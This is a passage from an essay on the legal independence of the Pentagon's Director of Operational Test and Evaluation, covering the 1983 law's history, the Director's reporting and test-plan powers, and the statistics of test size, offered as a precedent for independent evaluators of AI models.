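# The legal independence of Pentagon operational testing as a precedent for AI evaluators

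## What operational testing is and why Congress made it independent

Operational testing is field testing of a military system under realistic combat conditions, with typical users operating it, to see whether it is effective and suitable. A radar is effective if its crew can find enemy aircraft with it in wartime conditions. It is suitable if an ordinary unit can keep it working with the unit's usual training, spare parts and time. In the United States, the military services run these tests themselves. Under a 1983 law, a civilian official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the tests and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

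The Director's office (the test office, or DOT&E) is part of the Pentagon, but the law makes it independent of the officials there who develop and buy weapons. That arrangement is relevant to people who test advanced AI models and worry about pressure from the companies that build them. To judge it, readers need to know how the Pentagon buys a weapon and who in that process wants the tests to come out well.

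### How the Pentagon buys a weapon

Every major weapon has a contractor that designs and builds it and a program office, the military organisation responsible for developing and buying it. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) outlines the route a large program took in the 1990s. The names of the steps have changed, and the Pentagon has also opened faster routes. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cited a count of roughly 110 efforts on the "middle tier" route alone. But the older route is the one the 1983 law fits.

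A program had to meet set criteria at each of a series of decision points, called milestones, before it could continue. The rules called for test planning to begin very early, with a joint master plan from the developmental and operational testers. At the second milestone, after the program had demonstrated its concept, officials decided how many units the contractor should make in low-rate initial production, a small early batch built before operational testing is over. Engineers then completed the design and tried to show that it met the contract's specifications, and operational testing followed. At the third milestone, the Defense Acquisition Board, a panel of senior officials, considered the cost, any change in the threat and the test reports, and made a recommendation on full-rate production. The Under Secretary of Defense for acquisition then decided, and the full-rate contracts came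 afterward.

By the time an ordinary soldier drives a new vehicle across a field, the program already has a design, a production line, a workforce, a budget and a promised delivery date. A bad result at that point creates problems for nearly everyone who hears it.

### Developmental and operational tests

The builder usually runs or helps run developmental testing, which takes place during design and checks whether the system meets its specifications. It starts with single components and computer models and works up to the complete system. Operational testers take the finished system and check whether troops can fight with it. A vehicle may pass developmental testing and fail operational testing because it meets every specification but is no use to a tired crew at night with the radios jammed.

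DOT&E's *Operational Test and Evaluation Report FY 1983* describes several such tests and shows their scale. Between October 1982 and January 1983 the Army tested its Multiple Launch Rocket System at Fort Bliss, Texas. The crews trained for fourteen weeks and spent six weeks on field exercises. Nine firing sections took part, two of them with West German and British crews. Two-thirds of the exercises included electronic warfare, with jamming and direction finding, and a tenth of the exercises took place under simulated nuclear, biological or chemical conditions. The Army also fired 144 rockets at the White Sands range to measure accuracy.

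Such a test is easily cut back. When the Army tested candidates for a new field radio in November 1982, the original plan called for about 20 test items and eleven weeks. Because the program was on an accelerated schedule, the testers got four items and four weeks, and they did not meet all their objectives. Testers call this a problem of adequacy. A test is adequate if it is large, realistic and well designed enough to support the conclusion people draw from it.

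Each service has its own operational test agency, separate from the commands that develop and use the weapons. In 1983 each agency answered to the chief of its service. The Army, Navy and Air Force had large agencies and the Marine Corps had a smaller one. Together they had more than 100 systems in some phase of testing that fiscal year. The Director's office, DOT&E, does not replace these agencies. It describes its current work as approving the test plans of the programs it oversees, observing the tests, analyzing the data itself and writing its own report.

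### The incentives of a program office

The National Research Council traced most of the problems with operational testing to the incentives of program managers, who win promotion by taking a program to the next milestone or into full-rate production. They have a strong reason to keep to the schedule and tend to put off fixing deficiencies. Operational testing also competes with development for money in the program's own budget, so a program in serious trouble may have the smallest test budget because development has used the rest. The program staff know more about the system than anyone else, and they have a reason to keep some of what they know from Congress if bad news could delay or end the program.

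The pressure can also affect how a test is scored. After a trial, a "scoring conference" of six to eight people, including representatives of the program manager, decides which apparent failures count and which to leave out of the regular evaluation. A tester whom the program staff can influence may also design the test partly around the staff's view of the system.

The council admitted that its account was simplified and slightly exaggerated. The account assumes that everyone involved is conscientious, so it doesn't depend on anyone lying. The council also gave a fair defence of program staff, noting that an engineer may know how to repair a fault and still fear that legislators, who cannot check the assurance, will cancel a sound program over it. Legislators in turn think about jobs in their districts. The council quoted government auditors who found in 1997 that the people developing weapons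 saw testing as a burden imposed by outsiders and considered some of the testers overzealous. We would expect that complaint whether the testers were doing their jobs or wasting everyone's time.

A company that builds AI models has a similar stake. An AI cyber evaluation tests how well a model can find and exploit software flaws or carry out an intrusion, often on a simulated network. The evaluators might give the model one vulnerable program, or a foothold on a mock company network, and see how far it gets. The developer has spent heavily before the test and earns the money back only after release. If the evaluators find that the model is good at breaking into computers, the developer may have to delay the release, limit who can use the model, or pay for extra safeguards. A weapons contractor wants the test to show a powerful system, but an AI developer often has the opposite interest and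 may prefer that the evaluators find nothing alarming, unless it hopes to sell the model to security teams. Outside evaluators run some of these tests today, largely on terms agreed with the developer.

### The complaints before 1983

Criticism of military testing was strong in the late 1960s, when each service planned, ran, judged and reported its own operational tests with little oversight from the Secretary of Defense. By the National Research Council's account, the test agencies lost staff quickly, often worked under the organisations that developed the weapons, and had layers of bureaucracy between them and the service chiefs. In 1971 Congress passed a law requiring the Pentagon to report operational test results to it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense told each service to give its operational testing to a field command independent of the developers.

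By 1983, operational testers no longer worked for the people who developed a weapon, but they still worked for a service that usually wanted it. On 23 June 1983, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs held a hearing on whether this partial independence was enough.

The most detailed evidence came from Frank Conahan, director for national security at the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress. In *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation*, Conahan (1983) acknowledged that testing had improved since the early 1970s but said the services still could not adequately simulate enemy threats. As of 1981, their simulators covered 61 percent of the potential threat from surface-to-air missile radars, 27 percent of the threat from airborne intercept radars, and none of the threat from airborne or shipborne jammers. The Navy was about to deploy a cruiser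 with the new Aegis air defense system, although no target existed that could reasonably stand in for a supersonic sea-skimming missile.

His account of the B-52 bomber's new offensive avionics illustrates most of these problems. The Air Force approved the multibillion-dollar system for production in July 1979 but did not begin operational testing until June 1980. Only a few of the necessary threat simulators were available, and some of those malfunctioned. The test continued because the Air Force was eager to replace the old equipment and had set a one-year limit for testing. The test report recommended filling the gaps with computer simulations. The test manager told the auditors that these simulations did not exist and that he could not be sure the system would counter the threat. The Air Force deployed it anyway and planned to make any needed modifications later.

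In other cases the testers did their job but the service overruled them. In 1982 the Navy's test force evaluated the F/A-18 as an attack aircraft, noted inadequate range and other deficiencies, and recommended against approving it for service use. That December the Navy recommended full production, saying it had corrected the problems or would correct them. The Army put off critical tests of a radar, a fire direction system and an air defense system until after production units were available. Conahan also named the Pershing II and Patriot missiles, the M-1 tank and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun as programs the Army had pushed forward although tests had identified major problems.

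Congress often did not hear about any of this. It relied in part on Congressional Data Sheets, short program summaries with a section on operational testing. The auditors looked at 14 of them. The F/A-18 sheet did not mention the range problem that the Navy's own testers had identified. The sheet on the Tomahawk cruise missile left out the number of test flights and failures, and it overstated the missile's accuracy with a conventional warhead. The sheets also left out the Army testers' finding that electronic noise could disturb the Sergeant York.

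The auditors had selected these cases, and Conahan did not say how many programs had gone well, so his testimony cannot show how common bad testing was. The data sheets are stronger evidence for the narrower complaint, because members of Congress had received summaries that omitted findings by the military's own testers. The auditors had reported the same fault in 1979 and 1980.

### The debate of 1983

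Senator William Roth opened the hearing by explaining why the tests were poor, in remarks that Acquisition Talk reprinted in *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019). He said that contractors' staff sometimes carried out the tests, and that a skilled technician whose job depends on production is a poor substitute for a typical soldier. The official in charge of testing had no direct say over its funding and had to go through the Under Secretary responsible for buying the weapons. Roth was most bothered that a weapon "creates a momentum of its own", since officers and civilians in the Pentagon had staked their reputations on it, just as the contractor had staked its profits. He did not think the wish to move fast was all bad, but he wanted an independent check to go with it.

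Before Congress made operational testing independent, a Director of Defense Test and Evaluation had overall responsibility for it. The director reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who was also responsible for developing the weapons being tested. *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons* (Asman, 1983), a short paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, quoted a congressional staffer who compared the Defense Department to students who write and grade their own exams. Senator David Pryor of Arkansas, who sponsored the amendment that became law, used the same comparison.

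Pryor belonged to the Military Reform Caucus, a bipartisan group of senators and representatives that favoured simpler and cheaper weapons. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*, which is firmly on the reformers' side, describes how the group chose testing as its cause. Pentagon insiders had been passing test results to journalists, and by 1982 the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* were steadily publishing stories about failed weapon tests. Pryor sent his staff to meet some of the people behind the stories, and together they drafted an amendment to create an office outside the acquisition bureaucracy.

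Pentagon leaders and the defense industry objected strongly. Much of what survives of their case comes from their opponents, who had no reason to present it well. The Stimson Center cites a *Washington Post* headline from the week after the hearing, "Buy Arms Now, Test Them Later, Defense Aide Says". The main worry was that a new office would add bureaucracy and lengthen a process that already took too long. The Pentagon was then trying to shorten it, partly by running development and production at the same time. When the auditors criticised its test equipment, the department replied that its existing policies dealt with the problem.

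A rule that production must wait for a test and a report delays good weapons as well as bad ones, and the buyers cannot know beforehand which they have. Asman oversimplified when he answered concerns about delay by saying that an independent office would hold up only weapons that did not work. Conahan accepted that testing could cause delay, and supported better operational testing "even at the expense of delaying a program". He was less sure than Asman of the remedy. His office backed the thrust of S. 1170, the bill then before the committee, but he called a new Director only one way to do the job. He suggested that the services' existing test agencies might instead report directly to the Secretary of Defense, and perhaps even to Congress.

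The Senate voted on 14 July 1983, three weeks after the hearing, and backed Pryor's amendment to the annual defense bill by 91 to 5, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Some of that support surely came from conviction. But *A Bad Idea for Testing* (1983), an editorial in the trade magazine Aviation Week, said that Senate leaders wanted to pass the defense bill before the August recess and to save the money for the MX nuclear missile, and had accepted the testing office as a compromise, "at least for the moment". The editorial opposed the amendment, but its account is compatible with the reformers'. Some of the 91 senators may not have wanted the office very much, which may matter for how hard they defended it afterwards.

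### The law and the scandals behind it

Opponents tried to weaken the amendment when the two chambers reconciled their bills but, by the Stimson Center's account, largely failed. President Reagan signed the defense authorization act, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 98-94* (1983), on 24 September 1983. Section 1211 requires the Director to report directly to the Secretary of Defense, "without intervening review or approval", and makes the Director independent of all the department's research and development officials. Nobody may begin operational testing of a major defense acquisition program, a large program subject to the strictest rules, until the Director has approved the test plan in writing. Under the last rule, the production gate, the department may not take such a program beyond low-rate initial production until the Director has reported on the tests to the Secretary and to four committees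 of Congress.

The reformers did not get everything they wanted. S. 1170, as Conahan described it, would have had the Director prescribe how the services organise their operational testing. Section 1211 omits that power, so the services kept their own agencies and the right to arrange them. Asman had wanted the Director to have a fixed term, but the act does not set one.

Recent accounts often trace the law to two scandals. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), attributes it to the malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam and the embarrassing test failures of the Sergeant York. Senator Warren's office gives the same two causes but cites POGO for them, so its account is not independent evidence.

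The M16's failures dated from the Vietnam years and fit more naturally with the criticism that led to the reforms of 1971, although a long article in the *Atlantic* in June 1981 had brought them back to public attention. The Sergeant York gun had critics before the 1983 law. The *Atlantic* ran a piece on it in October 1982, and Conahan named it twice at the hearing. But the Army was still testing it at Fort Bliss in June and July 1983, on a prototype that the testers had for eleven days, and DOT&E listed further tests for May 1984 and for March and April 1985, the later ones on production guns. The Sergeant York was therefore one of a dozen examples used to argue for the law, but the finding that it was not operationally effective and the Secretary's decision to cancel it came in 1985, two years after the law.

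Sources link the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, an armoured troop carrier featured in a well-known book and film about rigged tests, to different reforms. The Stimson Center includes it in the run-up to the 1983 law, and Conahan did complain that the Bradley's data sheet left out the weakness of its armour. POGO, however, connects the dispute over unrealistic Bradley tests with a 1986 amendment that added live fire testing, in which real munitions are fired at a system to see how well it survives.

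### An empty post

Section 1211 took effect on 1 November 1983, according to the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, and the Pentagon set up the office that month without a Director. In October 1984, Congress included a section on implementing the law in the next defense authorization act. President Reagan did not announce a nominee until 6 February 1985, when the White House issued *Nomination of John E. Krings* (1985). DOT&E's *Directors, Past and Present* lists Krings as taking office on 18 April 1985, seventeen and a half months after the law took effect.

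The office issued a report for fiscal 1983 during the gap. The report must date from before May 1984, because it lists tests in that month as still to come. It opens by stating that it "does not discuss specific weapon system performance or deficiencies", and the unclassified version covers matters such as schedules, test ranges and shortages of targets. The statute did not strictly require more, because the verdict on a weapon belongs in the separate report on that program. Still, Congress had created the office because it was not hearing about deficiencies. Section 1211 also has no clause on who should approve test plans or sign reports while the post is vacant, although the production gate depends on the Director's report.

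Krings had spent almost thirty years at McDonnell Aircraft, most of them as a test pilot, and was running the company's Navy and Marine Corps group when Reagan chose him. McDonnell built the F/A-18, which the Navy had recommended for production over its own testers' objections. The act required the appointee to be a civilian and fit for the job, but it did not bar people who came from contractors.

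In 1987 government auditors found that the staff of the office he built observed too few tests on site and relied on the services' own reports so heavily that many of the office's supposedly independent assessments repeated service documents word for word. Officials there accepted the findings and blamed a shortage of staff. The auditors also thought the office had improved the services' test plans, where it had put most of its early effort. The National Research Council judged that by 1998 the office had corrected many of the faults and relied less on what the services told it.

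## Appointment, removal and the right to report to Congress

Section 1211 of the 1983 act survives, much amended, in two sections of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the title on the armed forces. Section 139 creates the post of Director and sets out its duties, and section 4171 covers the tests and reports on individual programs. Together they give the Director some independence in the job, which depends on who can appoint, dismiss or give orders to the Director. They give much stronger protection to the Director's ability to put findings before the Secretary and Congress without anyone else editing them.

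### Appointment and removal

The President appoints the Director "from civilian life", with the Senate's consent. A serving officer would depend for promotion on a service that usually wants the weapon being tested, so the civilian rule removes one source of pressure. The President must also choose "without regard to political affiliation and solely on the basis of fitness". But section 139 lists no qualifications, and in practice only the Senate can check whether the President has followed this second rule.

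The present Director, Amy Henninger, came partly from the defense industry, as Krings had. She once worked as an engineer at McDonnell Douglas and also advised an earlier Director on software and cybersecurity, according to her written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger* (2025).

The President may remove the Director and must then tell both Houses of Congress why. Section 139 does not limit the acceptable reasons, require advance notice or set a deadline for the explanation. A President could therefore dismiss a Director over an unwelcome test report and tell Congress that he wanted new leadership. The clause is still useful because a Secretary who wants a Director gone has to persuade the President, and members of Congress can question the President's explanation in public.

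Section 139 sets no fixed term for the Director, who therefore serves at the President's pleasure. Wifcon's *Sense of Congress on Term of Office* records that Congress declared in the defense act for fiscal 2008 that the term should be at least five years, but only as a "sense of Congress", a nonbinding statement of opinion. The Senate Armed Services Committee, which proposed the wording, believed that a minimum term would strengthen the independence the law was meant to provide.

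### Independence from the people who buy weapons

Section 139 requires the Director to consult closely with the two under secretaries who handle acquisition and research, but makes the Director and the Director's staff independent of them and of "all other officers and entities" responsible for acquisition. An acquisition official may argue with one of the office's analysts about a failed test but may not tell the analyst what to conclude.

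The clause protects the Director from acquisition officials but leaves the Secretary of Defense in command. The rest of section 139 makes the Director the Secretary's principal adviser on operational testing and has the Director set testing policy "by authority of the Secretary of Defense". This does not fit a broader reading in which the Director is also independent of the Secretary, on the grounds that the Secretary oversees acquisition along with everything else in the department.

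Section 139 also bars the Director from having responsibility for developmental testing, although the Director may advise the officials who run it. Congress added this ban in December 1987. If the Director ran developmental tests, the office would later have to judge a design it had helped shape and might be slow to notice its own mistakes.

Because of the separation, operational testers may not find a fault until it is expensive to fix. While working on the fiscal 2017 defense bill, Congress considered moving the developmental test office under the Director. It dropped the idea from the final version, according to the trade publication Inside Defense, though lawmakers remained concerned about the balance between the two organisations. Henninger told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2025 that she wanted closer coordination between the two kinds of testing, with her office involved from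 the start of a program. The law allows this as long as her office only gives advice. But the more a program follows that advice, the harder it is for the office to assess the result as an outsider.

### The routes to Congress

The Director's best-protected route to Congress is the report on an individual program. Under section 4171 of the U.S. Code, the Director analyses the results once operational testing of a major program ends and gives an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. The report goes to the Secretary, the two under secretaries and the armed services and appropriations committees of both Houses. The committees must receive it "in precisely the same form and with precisely the same content" as the Secretary did. The Secretary may attach comments but may not change the report.

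This identical-report rule dates from the original law and has kept nearly the same wording, though Congress moved it out of section 139 in 1989. It addresses the omissions that Conahan's auditors had found in the Congressional Data Sheets. A Secretary who disagrees with a report must say so in a separate document, and members of Congress can read both.

The annual report covers all operational and live fire testing in the past fiscal year, and the Director must send it by 31 January to the Secretary, the under secretaries, the heads of the military departments and Congress "concurrently". Simultaneous delivery has much the same effect as the identical-report rule, which section 139 does not repeat for the annual report, because the Secretary has no legal right to see the finished report first. The Director may use the report to comment on test ranges and funding, and so can tell Congress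 about a shortage of money without waiting for the Secretary to raise it. Since 2002 the report must also assess any waivers of testing requirements and any departures from the test plans.

The services see the annual report early. Until 2019 the Secretary and the heads of the military departments had a general right to comment on it. Congress then rewrote the clause, and the Director must now ask the military departments for comments on a draft and print them in an appendix. The Director sets the deadline and may publish without the comments if they are late. A separate 2017 law lets the departments send Congress their own response within 45 days of the report. These arrangements give the services time to lobby for softer wording and a fair chance to correct errors, but do not give them a veto.

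The annual report to Congress nearly ended. In 2016 Congress gave it an end date of January 2021, then extended the date twice and removed it on 27 December 2021. Another part of the 2016 act terminated the reporting duty on 31 December 2021, and the U.S. Code still carries a note about that provision. A Pentagon lawyer who cited the note to argue that the duty has lapsed would seem to have a weak case, because Congress wrote new requirements for the report in 2022 and in December 2025, which would make no sense if the report no longer existed.

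The Director must also comply with requests for information about operational testing from Congress or from any committee of either House, so a committee doesn't have to wait for the annual report in January. But this duty does not let a committee order the Director to examine a program. At her confirmation hearing, Henninger agreed to report concerns about safety and effectiveness but would not commit to reviewing weapons that Congress flagged, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *At Hearing, Nominee to Lead Weapons Testing Office Commits to Exposing the Truth* (2025). Congress has to legislate to give the Director an assignment, as it did in December 2025, when it required the Director to assess three programs in the annual report, including the command and control architecture for missile defense of the United States.

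### What "reports directly to Congress" means

The Director sends reports to Congress but does not work for it. DOT&E's *Background* page accurately states that the Director's *reports*, by statute, go directly to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. People often describe the Director, less carefully, as an official who reports directly to Congress. For example, an August 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) called the post an independent authority that "reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and Congress".

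An older Pentagon page, the Department of Defense's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E)*, placed the Director "under the authority, direction, and control" of the Secretary. Congress cannot dismiss or promote the Director, and it cannot give the office instructions without passing a law. The Secretary can reorganise the office. In May 2025 he ordered it to drop functions that the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the current name of Conahan's old agency.

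Section 139 also lets the Director communicate views without anyone else's approval, but only to the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary. It gives no similar right to go to Congress, which the Director reaches through required reports and answers to committees' requests. A Director who phoned a senator to warn of a bad test, without a request from the senator's committee, would have no explicit protection in section 139. Henninger nonetheless promised the Senate Armed Services Committee in writing that, if data and discussion did not settle a dispute, she would tell it when officials were trying to advance a program whose tests suggested it needed more work. Her promise is useful, but it binds only her. Committees can better protect themselves with a standing request for test information, which the Director would be required to answer.

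An inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct inside a department, is in a similar position but has somewhat more protection against dismissal. The President can remove one, but the Inspector General Act requires 30 days' notice to Congress and detailed reasons. The notice gives members time to object before the removal takes effect, but President Trump ignored the requirement when he dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. The Director has the stronger position in reporting to Congress, because an inspector general's regular reports go first to the head of the department, who has 30 days to pass them on with comments.

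Members of some regulatory commissions have had much stronger personal independence than the Director. Congress gave them fixed terms of several years and allowed the President to remove them only for causes such as neglect of duty. That arrangement would be hard to copy for the Director. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in this way, and a single Director inside the Pentagon might have no better claim to protection. The jobs also differ, since commissioners decide cases and make rules, while the Director mostly gives opinions to decision-makers.

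### How the wording changed

The 1983 law gave the Director a stronger place in the hierarchy than the current law does, because it required the Director to report directly to the Secretary. Congress added the word "personally" to this requirement in 1986, but deleted the requirement in November 1993. The U.S. Code records the deletion without a reason. The Director was already independent of research and development officials, and the same amendment extended that independence to all officials responsible for acquisition. Congress may have thought this broader clause made the reporting requirement unnecessary, but the wording alone doesn't show whether it did.

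For the next ten and a half months, section 139 did not expressly guarantee that the Director could reach the Secretary without going through someone else. In 1994 GAO supported most of a large package of acquisition reforms before Congress but opposed most of its changes to the testing laws. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* said these changes addressed "perceived rather than documented problems" and would weaken an important control over weapons buying. The act that passed in October 1994 gave the Director the right, still in force, to communicate views to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary without any other department official's approval.

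The right of access does not fully replace the deleted sentence. The old wording required the Director to report to the Secretary personally. The new wording guarantees access to the Secretary but leaves open who supervises the Director day to day, as long as it is not an acquisition official. A Secretary could probably have the Director report to the Deputy Secretary without breaking the law. This may matter little for a finding about a particular weapon, because the Director can still go directly to the Secretary. It matters more for the office's standing, because other officials can see whom the Director reports to.

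A year later, in 1995, the House National Security Committee recommended repealing all of section 139 as part of an effort to slim down the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The Senate unanimously passed a resolution against repeal in August, but the repeal provision was still in the draft that House and Senate negotiators were discussing in December. In his floor speech *Operational Test and Evaluation*, Pryor (1995) called repeal "irresponsible" and included a letter he had signed with Senators Roth and Charles Grassley. The senators argued that the Pentagon would still have to test weapons after repeal, but that nobody would know who should approve the test plans or provide an independent evaluation. They also pointed out that the office was already one of the smallest in the Pentagon.

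Pryor was not a neutral judge of his own amendment, but his practical point was sound, and Congress kept the section. The episode also shows how vulnerable the Director's independence is. A committee could have ended it with one provision in a defense bill hundreds of pages long, without the President or Secretary dismissing anyone. The provision failed partly because the law's original sponsors were still in the Senate to object.

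Since the latest change, in December 2025, the first duty on the Director's list in the U.S. Code has been to ensure that all operational testing aligns with and supports the objectives of the defense acquisition system. A program manager could argue that the system is meant to deliver weapons quickly, so a Director who asks for another four months of testing is failing in a legal duty. The Director could reply that the system is also meant to deliver weapons that work, and that a test which exposes a bad one supports that objective.

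The amendment does not name anyone to settle such a dispute, so it would probably go to the Secretary. Congress left the independence clause unchanged and, in the same act, told the Secretary to request enough money for the office, so it is too early to call the new duty a retreat from independence. But Congress placed the Director outside the acquisition system in 1983 so that the Director would have no stake in its goals, and the new wording fits poorly with that purpose.

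### A hostile Secretary and a controlled report

Suppose the Director drafts a report finding a new missile ineffective, and the Secretary, who has publicly praised the missile, dislikes the draft. Once the Director formally submits the report, the Secretary can only add comments. Before then, however, neither section 139 nor section 4171 forbids the Secretary to ask for changes or requires the Director to tell Congress about the request. The identical-report rule therefore protects a Director who is willing to refuse. If the Director gives in, the committees receive an exact copy of a softened report, and the department has complied with the law.

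The Secretary also cannot withhold an unfavorable report without delaying full-rate production, which a major program may not enter until the committees have received the report. A committee that suspects interference can ask for the earlier drafts, which are arguably "information relating to operational test and evaluation", though the department might well resist. These protections do not help if the Director's own work is poor, as it was in the copied assessments of the 1980s, because the identical-report rule preserves whatever the Director writes.

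Warren's office wrote in 2026 that Congress had always intended there to be an unclassified report, but section 139 did not expressly require one until 1994. Even then, the requirement applied only if the Director sent Congress a classified report. The government also restricts access to some unclassified material, known as controlled unclassified information. A Director could therefore send Congress a detailed report marked as controlled, and the 1994 wording would not require a public version.

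While Lloyd Austin was Secretary, the Pentagon used this category to give officials and lawmakers a version of the annual report with controlled details and the public a less detailed one. Warren objected that the lack of detail could hinder efforts to fix problems with weapons, according to Defense Daily's *Warren Criticizes Pentagon's Decision To Limit Details In Public Report On Weapons Tests*. Congress closed the gap in the wording in December 2022. If the annual report is classified or controlled, the Director must at the same time send Congress a version with no restrictions on handling or distribution.

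The amendment requires an open version but does not specify how much it must contain. A Director could remove every finding that might embarrass a program, cite security and still satisfy section 139, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether security was the real reason. Committees that hold both versions can compare them, which provides some check. The amendment also requires only that the open version be sent to Congress. A separate law requires such reports to be posted online, as POGO pointed out after the Pentagon removed links to the annual reports from the test office's website in July 2026. The 2022 amendment covers only the annual report. Section 4171 does not require an open version of a report on an individual program, so the committees may receive the Director's full verdict on a weapon while the public sees only the summary in the annual report.

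## Authority over test plans and the production decision

A program office that could choose its own test might leave the Director with little to report, so Section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* gives the Director the power to approve test plans. The section also bars full production until the Director has reported, so that the report arrives in time to affect the decision.

The Director judges whether a test is adequate and gives an opinion on whether the weapon is effective and suitable, but an acquisition official decides whether to produce it. Suppose the Navy wants 1,000 of a fictional new anti-ship missile, the Lantern. Each one costs $2 million, and the Navy requires the missile to work at least 90 percent of the time.

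### Approving the plan

The Lantern program needs a test master plan long before anyone fires the weapon. The plan sets out the purpose, methods, schedule, cost and limits of all the program's testing. Under the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), the program manager sets up the working group that drafts the plan and updates it as the program reaches new decisions. The manual describes the plan as an agreement between the program manager and the people with a stake in testing. The Navy's operational testers then write a more detailed plan for each test.

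A program manager can press for an easier test from the first draft of the test plan. The Lantern's manager might propose five shots in calm water against one kind of target, and a delivery schedule that leaves no time for more. The budget may also allow only five. The document that states what the missile must do, which is written before the test plan, can limit the test too. If it doesn't mention jamming, the manager can argue that a test with jamming is unfair. The National Research Council noted that program staff have a strong incentive to write optimistic requirements, because these help a program win approval, and that some requirements turn out to be impossible to test. It recommended that operational testers help write the requirements.

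Section 4171 requires the Director to approve the adequacy of test plans, including "the projected level of funding", so the Director can reject even an excellent plan if the Navy can't afford to carry it out. Since the program pays for the test, its manager has a reason to resist every additional test shot.

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction implementing these rules, bars the test until the Director has approved the master plan, the test plan and the resources. The final documents are due 30 days before the test, unless the parties agree otherwise. By then the Navy has reserved a range and assigned ships, and a Director who refuses approval will be blamed for the delay. The instruction directs the testers and the program office to share drafts with the Director's staff "early and often". That should prevent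 most last-minute disputes, though staff who have spent two years negotiating a plan may find it hard to reject.

Refusing to approve the test plan is the closest thing the Director has to a veto. A major weapon cannot pass the production gate without an operational test, and the test cannot take place until the Director approves the plan. Section 4171 sets no deadline for the Director's answer and provides no appeal. In practice the Director could not refuse indefinitely, because the Secretary still runs the department and the President can dismiss the Director. But the program office has to negotiate with the Director, which it did not have to do with the Navy's testers before 1983.

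The Director can also designate a program as major for plan approval and reporting even if it doesn't meet the legal definition. The instruction lists grounds for designation, such as strong interest from Congress or a critical role in combat. A service therefore cannot be sure of avoiding the Director's oversight by keeping a program just below the cost threshold.

### How many missiles to fire

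For a major program, section 4171 lets the Director decide how many units the department buys for operational testing. For smaller programs, the service's own test agency decides. According to the *Test & Evaluation Management Guide* from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers, the Director first consults the program manager. Because a missile can be fired only once, the number bought limits how many live shots the Lantern's test can include.

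Suppose the missile has a true reliability of *p*, meaning that each shot succeeds with probability *p*, and that the shots are independent. The chance that all *n* shots succeed is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. After a perfect test, we want to know how bad the missile could be and still have a reasonable chance of producing that result. By convention, testers who want 90 percent confidence look for the reliability at which a perfect score would happen only 10 percent of the time. They set *p*ⁿ equal to 0.1 and solve for *p*:

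lower 90% confidence bound = 0.1^(1/*n*)

If all five shots succeed, the lower bound on the missile's success rate is 63 percent, so at this level of confidence the test cannot rule out a missile that fails more than a third of the time. The Navy requires a 90 percent success rate, which would take at least 22 straight successes to support.

| Shots, all successful | Lower 90% bound on reliability | Chance that a missile with 80% reliability gets a perfect score |
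|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 33% |
| 10 | 79% | 11% |
| 22 | 90% | 0.7% |
| 45 | 95% | less than 0.01% |

A missile with 80 percent reliability falls well short of the requirement, but it has a one-in-three chance of succeeding on all five shots of the manager's test. It would almost never succeed on all 22 shots of the longer test. The additional 17 missiles cost $34 million, and whoever decides whether to buy them also decides whether the test can show that the Lantern meets its requirement. A manager who can cut the test to five shots doesn't need to influence anyone's conclusions afterwards.

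More shots also give a good missile more chances to fail. A Lantern with a true reliability of 95 percent, better than the Navy asked for, has only about a 32 percent chance of 22 successes in a row. One failure in 22 lowers the bound to 83 percent, and the Navy would need 37 successes in 38 shots to get back to 90. Program managers are therefore right about the arithmetic when they complain that a strict test will probably make a sound missile look doubtful.

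The calculation also assumes that all the shots are fired under similar conditions. If the testers divide 22 shots among day, night, jamming and rough seas, they get five or six in each, and a perfect record in jamming supports a reliability of only 63 to 68 percent there. The National Research Council gave the example of a missile that should hit 80 percent of the time. To estimate its hit rate to within five percentage points with 90 percent confidence, the testers would have to fire about 148 of a planned 1,000 missiles. The council thought critics could fairly object to using up 15 percent of the arsenal on tests. It concluded that, with a reasonable amount of testing, the Director often cannot use standard statistics alone to certify that a complex system is effective.

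Adequacy is therefore partly a judgment. The Director may accept ten shots if engineers understand the missile's motor well and developmental tests have already exercised its guidance. The Department of Defense instruction encourages testers to combine data from several kinds of test, including the contractor's, using Bayesian methods, which update an estimate as new evidence arrives. This can greatly reduce the number of missiles fired. But someone has to decide how much weight to give shots by the contractor's technicians when estimating how the missile will perform with a tired crew, and giving those shots more weight has the same effect as a larger *n*. The instruction calls for a formal process to decide which earlier data qualify.

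The same arithmetic applies to failures in an AI cyber evaluation. If a model fails to break into a test network in five independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 37 percent at the same level of confidence. After 22 failures the limit falls to 10 percent, which may still be worrying because an attacker can try again.

### Running and scoring the test

Suppose the Director gets all 22 missiles. The Department of Defense instruction requires them to represent the missiles that the factory will make at full rate, with the intended production software. The service reviews the missile and certifies that it is ready, and a manager with a delivery date to meet has a reason to want that certificate early.

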